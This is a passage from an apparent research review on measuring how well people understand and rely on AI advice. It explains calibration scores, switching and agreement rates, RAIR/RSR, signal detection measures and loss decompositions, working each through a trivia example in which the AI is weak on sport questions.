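| 82% accurate on everything | 82% | 0 of 18 | 0.148 |
| 90% outside sport, 50% on sport | 82% | 10 of 18 | 0.122 |
| 90% outside sport, 20% on sport | 82% | 10 of 18 | 0.140 |

The user in the last row knows where the AI is weak but overestimates how weak it is. Of the three measures, only the Brier score distinguishes her from the user in the row above.

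The scores of 0.148 and 0.122 are close because most of each is beyond the user's control. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the user states *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first part comes from not knowing which individual answers are wrong, and it averages 0.122. Only the second part measures what she doesn't know about the AI's accuracy in each region, and it averages 0.026 for the user who says 82% everywhere.

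On a test of 30 questions, luck in the AI's answers can easily outweigh a difference of this size. A researcher who knows the AI's true accuracy in each region can avoid the problem by comparing the stated probabilities with that accuracy instead of with the results on individual questions.

Asking users "How often is the AI right about sport?" also hints that sport might matter, so a correct answer doesn't show that they would recognise a sport question unprompted. One remedy is to mix questions from different topics, ask users how likely the AI is to be right on each one, and average their answers by topic. The averages then show whether users recognise the topic as well as whether they remember the AI's accuracy on it.

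### Working out beliefs from many estimates

Researchers can also infer how able a person thinks an AI is from many small estimates. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) does this with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam. In its basic form, the number of questions that person *i* gets right in set *j* depends on *a<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>j</sub>*, the person's ability minus the set's difficulty, with some random variation. Neither quantity can be observed directly, but both can be estimated from the scores of many people on many sets. A set on which nearly everyone does badly is probably hard, and a person who does well even on hard sets is probably able. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best account for all the scores.

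Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to people's guesses about scores. Each of 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. With the estimates of the partner's scores in place of real scores, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the partner's ability as participant *i* perceives it, and *d<sub>j</sub>* is how hard set *j* seems for that partner.

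The researchers then tested whether people credit an AI with one general ability or with a separate ability for each of the four topics. They compared how well a model of each view predicted participants' estimates for their last four sets. With AI partners, the single-ability model typically assigned a probability of about 16% to the estimate a participant actually made, and the four-ability model about 18%. Guessing at random among the 13 possible scores would give 8%. So people did distinguish between topics, though the extra abilities improved the predictions only a little.

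Participants also thought an AI's abilities were more alike across topics than they were. The AI and human partners varied across topics in nearly the same way, but participants saw the abilities as much more strongly correlated in the AI. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores after every set, but their estimates of an inaccurate AI's score on each topic stayed too close to its overall average. In the running example, someone like this might move from estimating 82% on every topic to 86% outside sport and 66% on sport, and stop there. Her Brier score would be 0.128, so she would have most of the benefit of knowing the true figures.

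Whether her estimate of 66% should change her decisions on sport depends on whether she thinks she can do better herself. Researchers comparing knowledge with decisions therefore have to ask people about their own ability as well as the AI's, as Kelly and colleagues did. In that study, participants' estimates of their own scores changed little even after feedback.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize such beliefs from one question to another. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The change shows how relevant they thought that answer was to the first question. In the running example, a researcher could show users a wrong answer about football and see whether they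 lower their estimates for tennis, chemistry, both or neither.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about whether it would get the other right. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program on people's responses as they came in and used it to choose pairs that were more likely to change beliefs. They collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. A model trained on the responses predicted that people would revise their beliefs after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. For example, people might conclude that an AI that fails an easy question will fail a hard one, but infer little about the hard question if it gets the easy one right.

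The researchers then checked whether eight language models, all now several generations old, performed as people would expect. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who needed to be 99% sure because mistakes would be very costly, it came last. People who saw it answer one question correctly expected it to answer others correctly that it got wrong. But all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 in this high-stakes case, and the researchers calculated those scores from the trained model's estimates of people's beliefs instead of from new answers. The drop in GPT-4's ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that most single answers leave beliefs unchanged.

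### Paying for estimates, and when to ask

People may be careless with estimates if nothing depends on them, so some researchers pay for accuracy. Payments based on squared error reward honesty. If someone believes the AI is right half the time on sport and states *q*, her expected squared error (Brier score) is 0.25 + (0.5 − *q*)², which is lowest when *q* is 0.5. Kovach and colleagues used squared error to set participants' chance of winning a $6 bonus for their judgements about the photographs. They told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance, because earlier research had found that explaining the formula in detail can lead people to misreport.

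It is less clear that payment changes what people say about an AI. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 people read five transcripts of a 1950s American television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. For each transcript, participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group, and the researchers told only some participants how accurate it was. In a final questionnaire, the researchers asked participants how many of the five the AI had got right, with no reward for a correct answer.

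The researchers worried that people might adjust their answers to fit what they had already done, so they ran extra groups of 30 that answered the same question before seeing any of the AI's guesses, and paid them $1.50 for the correct number. Participants in both the original and extra groups expected the AI to get about three of the five right, or 60%, and the researchers found no significant difference in the spread of answers. Even those whose AI was right only once in five expected this before they learned its accuracy.

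This is some reassurance for researchers who ask unpaid questions at the end of an experiment, but the extra groups were small and differed from the main ones in both timing and payment. If paying people had lowered their estimates and asking early had raised them, the two effects could have cancelled out. Participants also gave a single estimate for the AI as a whole, so the result may not apply to questions about where it fails. Asking early didn't noticeably change people's stated beliefs, but it did change how often they switched to the least accurate AI's guesses.

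## Measuring how far users rely on the AI

To see whether users act on what they know about an AI's errors, researchers have to quantify users' decisions, and they have at least ten ways to do so.

Suppose user A takes the 100-question test from the running example. He is right on 70% of questions, and the AI is right on 50% of sport questions and 90% of the rest. He answers each question, sees the AI's answer and may then change his own. When the two answers differ, he switches to the AI's answer 70% of the time outside sport and 60% of the time on sport, whether or not the AI is right. The informed user, who knows these accuracy rates, always switches outside sport and never switches on sport.

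### Agreement, switching and delegation

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

*agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers*

A's first answers match the AI's on about 63 questions. He switches to the AI's answer on 25 of the other 37, so his agreement rate is 88%, compared with 90% for the informed user.

Most of this agreement does not come from reliance. A gave the 63 matching answers before he saw any advice, so he would have agreed with the AI 63% of the time even if he had ignored it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) call this share the match rate in *Not All Trust is the Same*. If the match rate is *m* and the switching rate is *s*, the agreement rate is *m* + *s*(1 − *m*). People whose judgement resembles the AI's can therefore agree with it often while rarely changing their minds.

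The switching rate leaves out the answers that matched from the start:

*switching rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ questions on which the first answer differed from the AI's*

The rate is 67% for A and 73% for the informed user. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used this formula in *Knowing About Knowing*. Raees and Papangelis give the same formula in the appendix to their review of 22 experiments, but their main text describes switching as a percentage of all decisions, which would make A's rate 25%.

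Advice is sometimes a number, such as a journey time, and users can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

If a driver expects a trip to take 40 minutes, the app predicts 60 and she settles on 45, she has given the advice a weight of (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. (The review's appendix prints this fraction upside down.) Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it gives 1. The best weight depends on the size of each side's errors. If their errors are independent and average zero, with standard deviations of *σ<sub>u</sub>* for the user and *σ<sub>a</sub>* for the app, a weight of *σ<sub>u</sub>*² / (*σ<sub>u</sub>*² + *σ<sub>a</sub>*²) gives the smallest average squared error. For a driver whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the best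 weight is 0.8 where the app's standard deviation is 5 minutes, but 0.2 in the old town on a Saturday if the app's is 20 minutes there.

Some systems let people hand over a case completely. The delegation rate is the number of cases they hand over divided by the number they could have handed over. They often have to choose before seeing the AI's answer, so their choice depends on how well they expect the AI to do on that kind of case. The informed user would delegate the 80 questions outside sport and answer the 20 sport questions herself, for a delegation rate of 80%. She would again expect to score 86.

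### Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance rates vary because researchers divide by different totals. The simplest rate is the share of wrong advice that users follow. The AI gives user A wrong advice on 18 questions. He already had the same wrong answer on 5.4 of them and switches to it on 8.1 of the other 12.6, so he follows 13.5 of the 18, or 75%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only the 8.1 right answers he gave up and divides them by all 37.2 disagreements, which gives 22%. Dividing the same 8.1 by the 12.6 disagreements in which A was right gives 64%.

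Under-reliance varies in the same way. A keeps a wrong answer against correct advice on 7.7 questions:

| Total used as the divisor | A's over-reliance | A's under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice (or all correct advice) | 75% | 9% |
| All disagreements | 22% | 21% |
| Disagreements in which the AI was wrong (or right) | 64% | 31% |

A's main fault seems to be following bad advice in the top row, but in the middle row his two faults are about equal. The two rates in the middle row add up to the share of disagreements in which he ends up wrong. The rest is his accuracy after initial disagreement:

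*accuracy after initial disagreement = right final answers after a disagreement ÷ all disagreements*

It is 58% for A and 77% for the informed user. Always following the AI would give 66%.

### RAIR and RSR

When people and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, there are four possible outcomes. He and colleagues name them as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | User A | Informed user |
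|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive AI reliance | 16.9 | 21.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Negative self-reliance | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Positive self-reliance | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative AI reliance | 8.1 | 5.6 |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that separate the cases in which the user should have switched from those in which she should not. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the user corrects when the AI offers the right one. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that she keeps when the AI offers a wrong one:

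*RAIR = positive AI reliance ÷ (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance)*

*RSR = positive self-reliance ÷ (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance)*

A has a RAIR of 0.69 and an RSR of 0.36, while the informed user has 0.88 and 0.56. She scores below 1 on both, although she makes the best possible use of what she knows about the two groups of questions. Outside sport, she follows the AI on 5.6 questions that she had answered correctly, and on sport she rejects its correct answer on 3. Both measures depend on whether the AI's answers turned out to be correct. If A knew where the AI is weak, he could raise his RSR from 0.36 to 0.56. To raise it to 1, he would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

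A user who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never switches has the reverse. If RAIR rises while RSR falls, users may simply have become readier to switch. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate this readiness from the ability to tell good advice from bad by borrowing two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In the terms used here, the formulas are:

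*d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)*

*c = −½ [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]*

Here *z(p)* is the value below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. A higher *d′* means that people are better at telling good advice from bad. A negative *c* means that they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive *c* towards rejecting it. A and the informed user are about equally inclined to accept advice, with *c* at −0.43 for A and −0.51 for the informed user. But A's *d′* is only 0.12, while the informed user's is 1.3.

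Berger and colleagues applied this approach to ten sets of data from earlier experiments, covering over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and the truth of news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, mostly because they seldom changed their minds, rather than because they judged well. By these averages, they ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, whereas always following the AI would have made them right in about 62%.

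RAIR and RSR leave out disagreements in which both the user and the AI are wrong, which can happen only when a question has more than two options. He and colleagues used logic questions with four options, so they had to exclude such cases from RAIR and RSR, but not from the switching rate. The two measures can also depend on very few answers. The AI in their study was wrong on two of the six questions in each set, so a participant's RSR for one set could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and was undefined if the participant had answered both questions wrong on their own. Averages over many participants are more reliable, but a single person's RSR may be mostly luck.

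Raees and Papangelis found three standards of appropriate reliance in their 22 experiments. RAIR and RSR belong to the standard concerned with disagreement, which ten experiments used. Another ten used the simplest standard. The table shows how many of the 22 experiments used each measure, along with its value for the running example. The experiments defined over- and under-reliance in various ways, and the values here use the simplest definition.

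| Measure | Needs a first answer? | Experiments | User A | Informed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | No | 13 | 75% | 61% |
| Under-reliance | No | 8 | 9% | 4% |
| Agreement rate | No | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Switching rate | Yes | 8 | 67% | 73% |
| RAIR | Yes | 10 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| RSR | Yes | 9 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Yes | 5 | 58% | 77% |
| Weight of advice | Yes | 1 | – | – |

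Sixteen experiments also reported plain accuracy. The review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these simpler measures are probably more common in the field than in the table.

### Inside and outside the failure region

By agreement and switching, A looks much like the informed user. His agreement rate is only two points lower than hers and his switching rate six points lower. If anything, he seems to rely on the AI slightly too little. The picture changes when the researcher calculates the same rates separately for sport:

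| | Outside sport | Sport | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, user A | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Agreement rate, informed user | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Switching rate, user A | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Switching rate, informed user | 100% | 0% | 73% |

A relies on the AI too little outside sport and far too much on sport, and the two errors nearly cancel out in the totals. To find out whether users act on what they know about a failure region, a researcher therefore has to report reliance inside and outside it separately. The difference between the two switching rates is especially informative, because it would be zero for someone who treated all advice alike. It is 10 points for A and 100 for the informed user.

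Even a researcher who splits RAIR and RSR by region needs to compare them with the informed user's values. On sport, the informed user never switches to the AI's answer, so her RAIR is 0 and her RSR is 1. Without the comparison, a user's RAIR of 0 on sport would look like a stubborn refusal to take good advice.

### When users give no first answer

In a one-step design, users see the AI's advice along with the question. They leave no first answer, so the researcher cannot tell whether someone who agrees with the AI has changed her mind. Berger and colleagues faced this problem in four of their ten sets of data and estimated switching from a control group that had judged the same cases without the AI. Suppose a share *c* of the control group chooses the AI's answer unprompted, and a share *t* of those with advice chooses it. Then a share 1 − *c* could have switched and a share *t* − *c* did:

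*estimated switching rate = (t − c) ÷ (1 − c)*

Half of the unaided users in the running example would give the AI's answer to sport questions. If 80% of a group who behave like A give it when they see the advice, the estimate is (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 60%, which is A's true rate. Calculating this separately for right and wrong advice gives estimates of RAIR and 1 − RSR, respectively.

The method assumes that the two groups are alike and that nobody moves away from the AI's answer after seeing it. Berger and colleagues calculated the rate for each case, recorded zero where the formula fails, and then averaged the results. Recording zero lowers the average when the whole control group had agreed with the AI, because nobody could have switched. It raises the average when the advice group moved away from the AI's answer, if that movement was only chance. More important for the gap between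 knowledge and reliance, the estimate describes a group, so a researcher cannot use it to check whether the people who passed a comprehension test were the ones who stopped switching on sport.

A two-step design, in which users answer before seeing the AI's advice and may then revise, avoids these problems, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used one. But answering first may change how people treat the advice. Spillner and colleagues compared the two designs with 298 participants, who imagined working in a student support office and predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The researchers fixed the AI's predictions in advance and made four of them wrong. The 146 participants in the two-step group gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and the other 152 saw the AI's immediately. About half of each group also saw an explanation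 of the AI's prediction.

Participants in the two-step group accepted wrong advice more often than the others, with odds about 1.6 times as high in the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.001). By contrast, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had found that answering first reduced over-reliance, and Fogliato and colleagues (2022) that veterinary radiologists agreed less with an AI when they answered first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a student's record were more open to a second opinion. They did not test this explanation, and their result depends on four wrong predictions that were the same for everyone. Participants also received £3 however well they did, so they had little reason to weigh the advice carefully.

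The effect of answering first probably varies with the task, so a switching rate from a two-step experiment may not describe what the same people would do with an ordinary tool that shows its advice immediately. The effect of explanations on reported trust also depended on the design. In the two-step group, participants who saw explanations reported more trust in the AI than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), but in the one-step group they reported less (3.09 against 3.25).

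### Accepting and checking in open-ended work

All these measures assume that the AI recommends one answer, which users accept or reject. A chatbot that plans a holiday or drafts a report gives them dozens of statements, and they may copy some, rewrite others and ignore the rest. Researchers can still plant errors in the AI's output and count how many survive:

*acceptance of flawed suggestions = flawed suggestions that remain in the finished work ÷ flawed suggestions shown*

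They need the same rate for sound suggestions, because a user who accepts 70% of the flawed ones might be accepting 70% of everything.

Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Those who accepted more of it tended to copy whole paragraphs, return to the model repeatedly and start without first working out what the task required. Some hesitated over the misinformation and then accepted it anyway. Counting the errors left in people's work would not distinguish this group from those who had noticed nothing.

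Users who check a suggestion, by opening a source or running code, may still miss an error, so Blanchard and colleagues distinguish trying to verify from succeeding. Suppose a user checks a share *v* of the AI's wrong statements, recognises the error in a share *d* of those, and accepts everything else. She then accepts a share 1 − *vd* of the wrong statements. A user who checks half of them and recognises 60% of the errors she checks accepts 70%, as does one who checks all of them and recognises 30%. Prompting the first user to check more often would help, but the second already checks everything and needs a better way to recognise errors.

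Users can also act on what they know about a failure region by checking the AI's answers there. In the running example, suppose a user can look up the right answer with some effort. Without looking anything up, the informed user is right on 90% of questions outside sport and 70% of sport questions. If she decides by topic alone, a lookup raises her chance of being right by 10 percentage points outside sport and 30 on sport. She should therefore look up only the sport questions if she counts the effort of a lookup as equal to losing between 0.1 and 0.3 of a right answer. A researcher who recorded only her final answers would see that she did well on sport but not that she had checked. Few studies record checking; only six of the 18 in Blanchard and colleagues' table examined verification.

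### The Offloading Score

Software developers who work with AI tools may have no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, therefore estimate how much of the work someone has handed over. They record the person's screen, clicks and typing, and software divides the recording into steps. For each step in which the person used AI, a language model writes out the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If the recorded work has *n* steps and the imagined version without AI has *m*:

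*Offloading Score = (m − n) ÷ m*

For example, a developer might finish a task in 20 steps, four of them with AI. If each of those four would have taken five steps by hand, *m* is 16 + 20 = 36 and the score is 16 ÷ 36, or 0.44.

The researchers tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. That group averaged 0.451, against 0.308 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group, but not significantly (p = 0.072), and the developers' own ratings of mental effort hardly differed between the groups. Their ratings of trust in the tools also revealed little about reliance, since 35 of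 the 40 chose 4 or 5 out of 5 and the ratings were almost unrelated to the score (a correlation of −0.07).

The score depends heavily on the imagined version of the work. Twenty of the developers each rated five of the replacement steps written for their own work, and judged over 85% at least passable (3 or more on a five-point scale). But the steps describe an average person, so an expert who could have done the job in two steps and a novice who would have needed ten may get the same score. The score also excludes any thinking that leaves no trace on the screen.

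A high score also does not mean that someone relied on the AI too much, since the AI may have done the work well. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore asked the developers ten questions about how their finished programs worked. Across all 40 developers, those who had offloaded more understood slightly less, but the correlation (−0.145) was too weak to distinguish from chance. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded 11 developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. However, the researchers chose these 11 because they did not fit the pattern, so excluding them was bound to strengthen the correlation.

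The researchers interviewed six of the developers to learn why people had relied on the tools as they did. Two were from the group that had offloaded a lot and understood little. They sometimes had not known that the AI had added a feature, and at other times had asked for a "typical" version of something and never checked what they got. Four of the seven people in this group who answered the survey question about their reasons had known how to do the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time.

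Five of the 11 developers who had offloaded a lot and understood their programs well gave a different reason. They had used AI for features that they did not know how to build. One developer described planning back and forth with it to avoid being confined to a single line of thinking. The two interviewees who had offloaded little had not known what the tools could do, and they had not been especially wary of AI. When the researchers showed them examples, they said they would have used the tools more.

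## Calculating the gap between what users know and what they do

User A's switching rates show where he misuses the AI's advice, but not why. He may not know that the AI is weak on sport, or he may know and follow it anyway. To tell these apart, a researcher can ask him what he believes about the AI's errors, calculate the score he would have got by acting on those beliefs, and compare it with his actual score.

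### Three scores for one test

The calculation needs four figures for each region: how often the AI is right, how often the user is right when working alone, and the user's estimates of both, which come from a comprehension test. The researcher uses the estimates to work out which choices the user should make. If each right answer earns one point, she should take the AI's answer wherever she thinks the AI is more accurate than she is.

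Suppose region *r* has *n<sub>r</sub>* questions. The AI's true accuracy there is *a<sub>r</sub>* and the user's is *u<sub>r</sub>*, while the user believes the figures are *â<sub>r</sub>* and *û<sub>r</sub>*. Then:

*informed benchmark = sum over regions of n<sub>r</sub> × (the larger of a<sub>r</sub> and u<sub>r</sub>)*

*belief score = sum over regions of n<sub>r</sub> × (a<sub>r</sub> if â<sub>r</sub> > û<sub>r</sub>, otherwise u<sub>r</sub>)*

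The user's beliefs decide the choices, but the true accuracies decide what the choices earn. The third score is the one the user actually got. Two subtractions give the result:

*cost of misunderstanding = informed benchmark − belief score*

*cost of not acting = belief score − actual score*

A mistaken belief lowers a user's score only if it changes a choice. Someone who thinks the AI is right on only 20% of sport questions, when it is right on 50%, would keep her own answers on sport either way. Someone who thinks it is right on 66% will also keep her own answers if she knows that she is right on 70%. If she thinks she is right on only 65%, she will follow the AI on sport and lose 4 points.

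People are often wrong about their own accuracy. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Among those working without AI, 79.5% were overconfident, and on average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. That much overconfidence would be harmless in the running example, because a user who thinks she is right 81% of the time should still defer to an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the AI were right only 75% of the time outside sport, the same overconfidence would lead her to reject its advice there, lowering her accuracy by 4 percentage points.

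Theorists sometimes study only the harm that comes from misunderstanding an AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who always acts on what she believes about an AI's chance of success. If she believes it is 70% when it is really 65%, she hands over too much work, and the quality of her work suffers under a wider range of conditions than if she knew the true figure. A worker who underestimates the AI avoids some of this harm but also loses some of the benefit. Real users may not always act on their beliefs, so researchers also have to measure the harm that comes from failing to do so.

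### A user who knows and a user who acts

User A knows all the true figures. User B knows that she is right on 70% of questions, but thinks the AI is right on 85% of questions in every topic. When she and the AI disagree, she switches to its answer 85% of the time, including on sport.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy of the AI, outside sport / on sport | 90% / 50% | 85% / 85% |
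| Choices these beliefs imply | Follow the AI except on sport | Always follow the AI |
| Actual switching rate, outside sport / on sport | 70% / 60% | 85% / 85% |
| Informed benchmark | 86 | 86 |
| Belief score | 86 | 82 |
| Actual score | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Cost of misunderstanding | 0 | 4 |
| Cost of not acting | 7.2 | 1.8 |

B knows less than A about the AI's errors but does better. She has one rough belief, which is right for four-fifths of the questions, and she mostly acts on it. A would beat her on any test of this knowledge, but he scores only 2.8 points more than someone who flips a coin at every disagreement.

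Most of A's loss comes from under-reliance. He loses 4.8 points by rejecting the AI's advice outside sport and 2.4 by following it on sport. A study limited to the failure region would therefore capture only a third of what he loses by not acting on what he knows.

Training may not recover all the points counted as lost. If B learned the true figures and acted on them in 85% of disagreements, as consistently as she acted on her old belief, she would score 83. She would gain 2.8 points instead of 4 because she would still sometimes act against what she had learned. Teaching A the true figures would not raise A's score.

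Caplin and colleagues asked the second kind of question, how people would do if their beliefs were right and they otherwise behaved as before. They measured how well each participant's confidence matched their accuracy, then used a regression to predict performance with that mismatch removed. The gap in accuracy between stronger and weaker participants (the interquartile range) was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it. The predicted gap with AI and perfect self-knowledge was 2.3 points, because the weakest participants also tended to misjudge themselves most. The researchers did not improve anyone's self-knowledge, so this prediction assumes that people who learned their own accuracy would behave like those who already knew it. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin replicated the study with radiologists reading chest X-rays and again found that both ability and accurate self-knowledge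 helped determine who gained from AI.

The loss from not acting on beliefs can be negative, unlike the loss from misunderstanding. If B kept her own answers on every sport question despite her stated belief, and always switched on the others, she would score 86, 4 points more than her beliefs would earn. Either she knows something about sport that the test missed, or she was lucky. Users who can tell which of their own answers are guesses may also beat their belief score, since the estimates by region leave that knowledge out. Researchers should keep these negative values in their averages, because if they replace them with zero, chance variation alone will produce a positive average loss.

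The measured gap also depends on when the researcher asks users what they believe. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist correctly states the AI's accuracy but then makes one of these mistakes on an X-ray. Her decision counts as a failure to act on what she knows if the researcher compares it with her belief about the AI, but as a misunderstanding if the researcher compares it with her final estimate of the chance of disease, because it fits that estimate. Researchers can locate such mistakes by asking for a probability both before and after the advice. Kovach and colleagues did this for every photograph and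 found that participants moved their estimates an average of 7 points towards the AI's answer.

### Splitting the loss without asking about beliefs

Most experiments record decisions but not beliefs about where the AI fails. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a way to split users' losses using decisions alone. It needs the user's own answer to each question as well as the final one. Applied to user A, it works as follows:

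1. The *rational baseline* is the best score open to someone who must either always follow the AI or always keep her own answers. Here it is 82, from always following the AI.
2. The *rational benchmark* is the score of someone who sees each question and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If the topic is the only clue to who is right, this is the informed benchmark of 86. The difference of 4 points is what an ideal user gains by combining the two.
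3. The *reliance level* is the switching rate, which is 67% for A, or 25 of 37 disagreements.
4. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score possible at that reliance level. The researcher ranks the disagreements by the AI's advantage over the user and accepts its answer from the top of the list until she has used up the 25 switches. All of them fall outside sport, and the score is 84.7.
5. *Reliance loss* is the distance from the rational benchmark to the mis-reliant one, 86 − 84.7 = 1.3 points. *Discrimination loss* is the rest, 84.7 − 78.8 = 5.9 points.

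So A loses few points by switching the wrong number of times and many by switching on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 4 points an ideal user could gain, which gives 0.32 and 1.48. Their sum is more than 1, so A does worse than he would by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues measure losses in points because a user's reliance level can be far from ideal and still lose no points. For example, if the AI and the user were equally accurate on every kind of question, any reliance level would earn the same score.

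*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) also separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes/no questions and a person follows it on 7, she gets all 10 right by overruling its three wrong answers, but only 4 by overruling three of its right ones.

But the split cannot show what A knows. Imagine a user C, who believes that the AI is right on 90% of long questions and 50% of short ones, when length actually makes no difference. Of the questions on which C and the AI disagree, 70% of those outside sport and 60% of those on sport happen to be long. C always acts on his belief, so he switches on every long question and never on a short one. His switching rates, score of 78.8 and losses of 1.3 and 5.9 are therefore the same as A's. Yet C's 7.2-point loss comes entirely from misunderstanding,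 while A's comes entirely from failure to act. A lesson about sport could raise C's score to 86, but A already knows everything in it. To tell A and C apart from their decisions alone, a researcher would have to think of sorting the questions by length.

The same problem arises for B. Her reliance loss of 1.8 points and discrimination loss of 4.0 resemble her two costs in reverse order only by coincidence. She has a reliance loss because she switches more often than the ideal user (in 85% of disagreements, against 73%), and a cost of not acting because she switches less often than her own beliefs imply.

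Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can arise because a user misjudges either the AI's chance of being right or her own. A user who judges both correctly but does not use that knowledge has the same loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides the effect of advice into the most an ideal user could gain from it and a "behavioral penalty" for using it badly. This penalty also does not separate misjudgment from failure to use what one knows. For A, the ideal gain over working alone is 16 points and the penalty is 7.2, but C would have the same penalty.

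### Three experiments reanalysed

The rational benchmark is hard to calculate for real questions because each one is different. If the researcher assumes the ideal user could have known the recorded outcomes, that user knows the right answer to every question. In the running example, this raises the benchmark from 86 to about 95, and A's discrimination loss from 5.9 points to 15.4. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark in their main analysis of three published experiments. They then repeated the analysis with a stricter benchmark, in which the ideal user could only distinguish groups of similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

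Lai and Tan (2019) asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. In all five versions that included the AI's prediction, participants did worse than they would have by always accepting it. Even an ideal user would have gained very little by also considering the participants' own answers. Researchers could therefore learn little about unused knowledge from this task, as with the MMLU questions that Mozannar and colleagues used.

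Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words, though their reliance loss was similar. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. It's not obvious how, since a single figure doesn't show which reviews the AI gets wrong, but it may have helped participants decide when their own impression was strong enough to override the advice.

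The second experiment, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either the AI or people working alone. The researchers found no further gain from explanations of the AI's answers, and suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so reducing their trust in general would have helped little.

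In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants judged whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Measured against the benchmarks, those who judged first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. Judging first seems to have brought their reliance closer to the right amount without helping them see when the AI was wrong.

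Participants in that experiment gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes/no prediction. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were better at the probabilities, partly because they scored higher on them. Some of that difference comes from the scoring formula, which gives 0.75 points per case to someone who always answers 50%, but an average of 0.5 to someone who guesses yes or no at random. It is more interesting that no fixed rule linked the two answers, because this means people's decisions did not simply follow from the probabilities they had just stated.

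### Do choices fit stated beliefs?

For decades, economists have used games to test whether people act on their beliefs. Two players each choose an option without seeing the other's choice, and the combination determines what both earn. Before or after choosing, a player states how likely the opponent is to pick each option. The researcher uses these probabilities to calculate which of the player's own options has the highest expected earnings, called her best reply, and checks whether she chose it.

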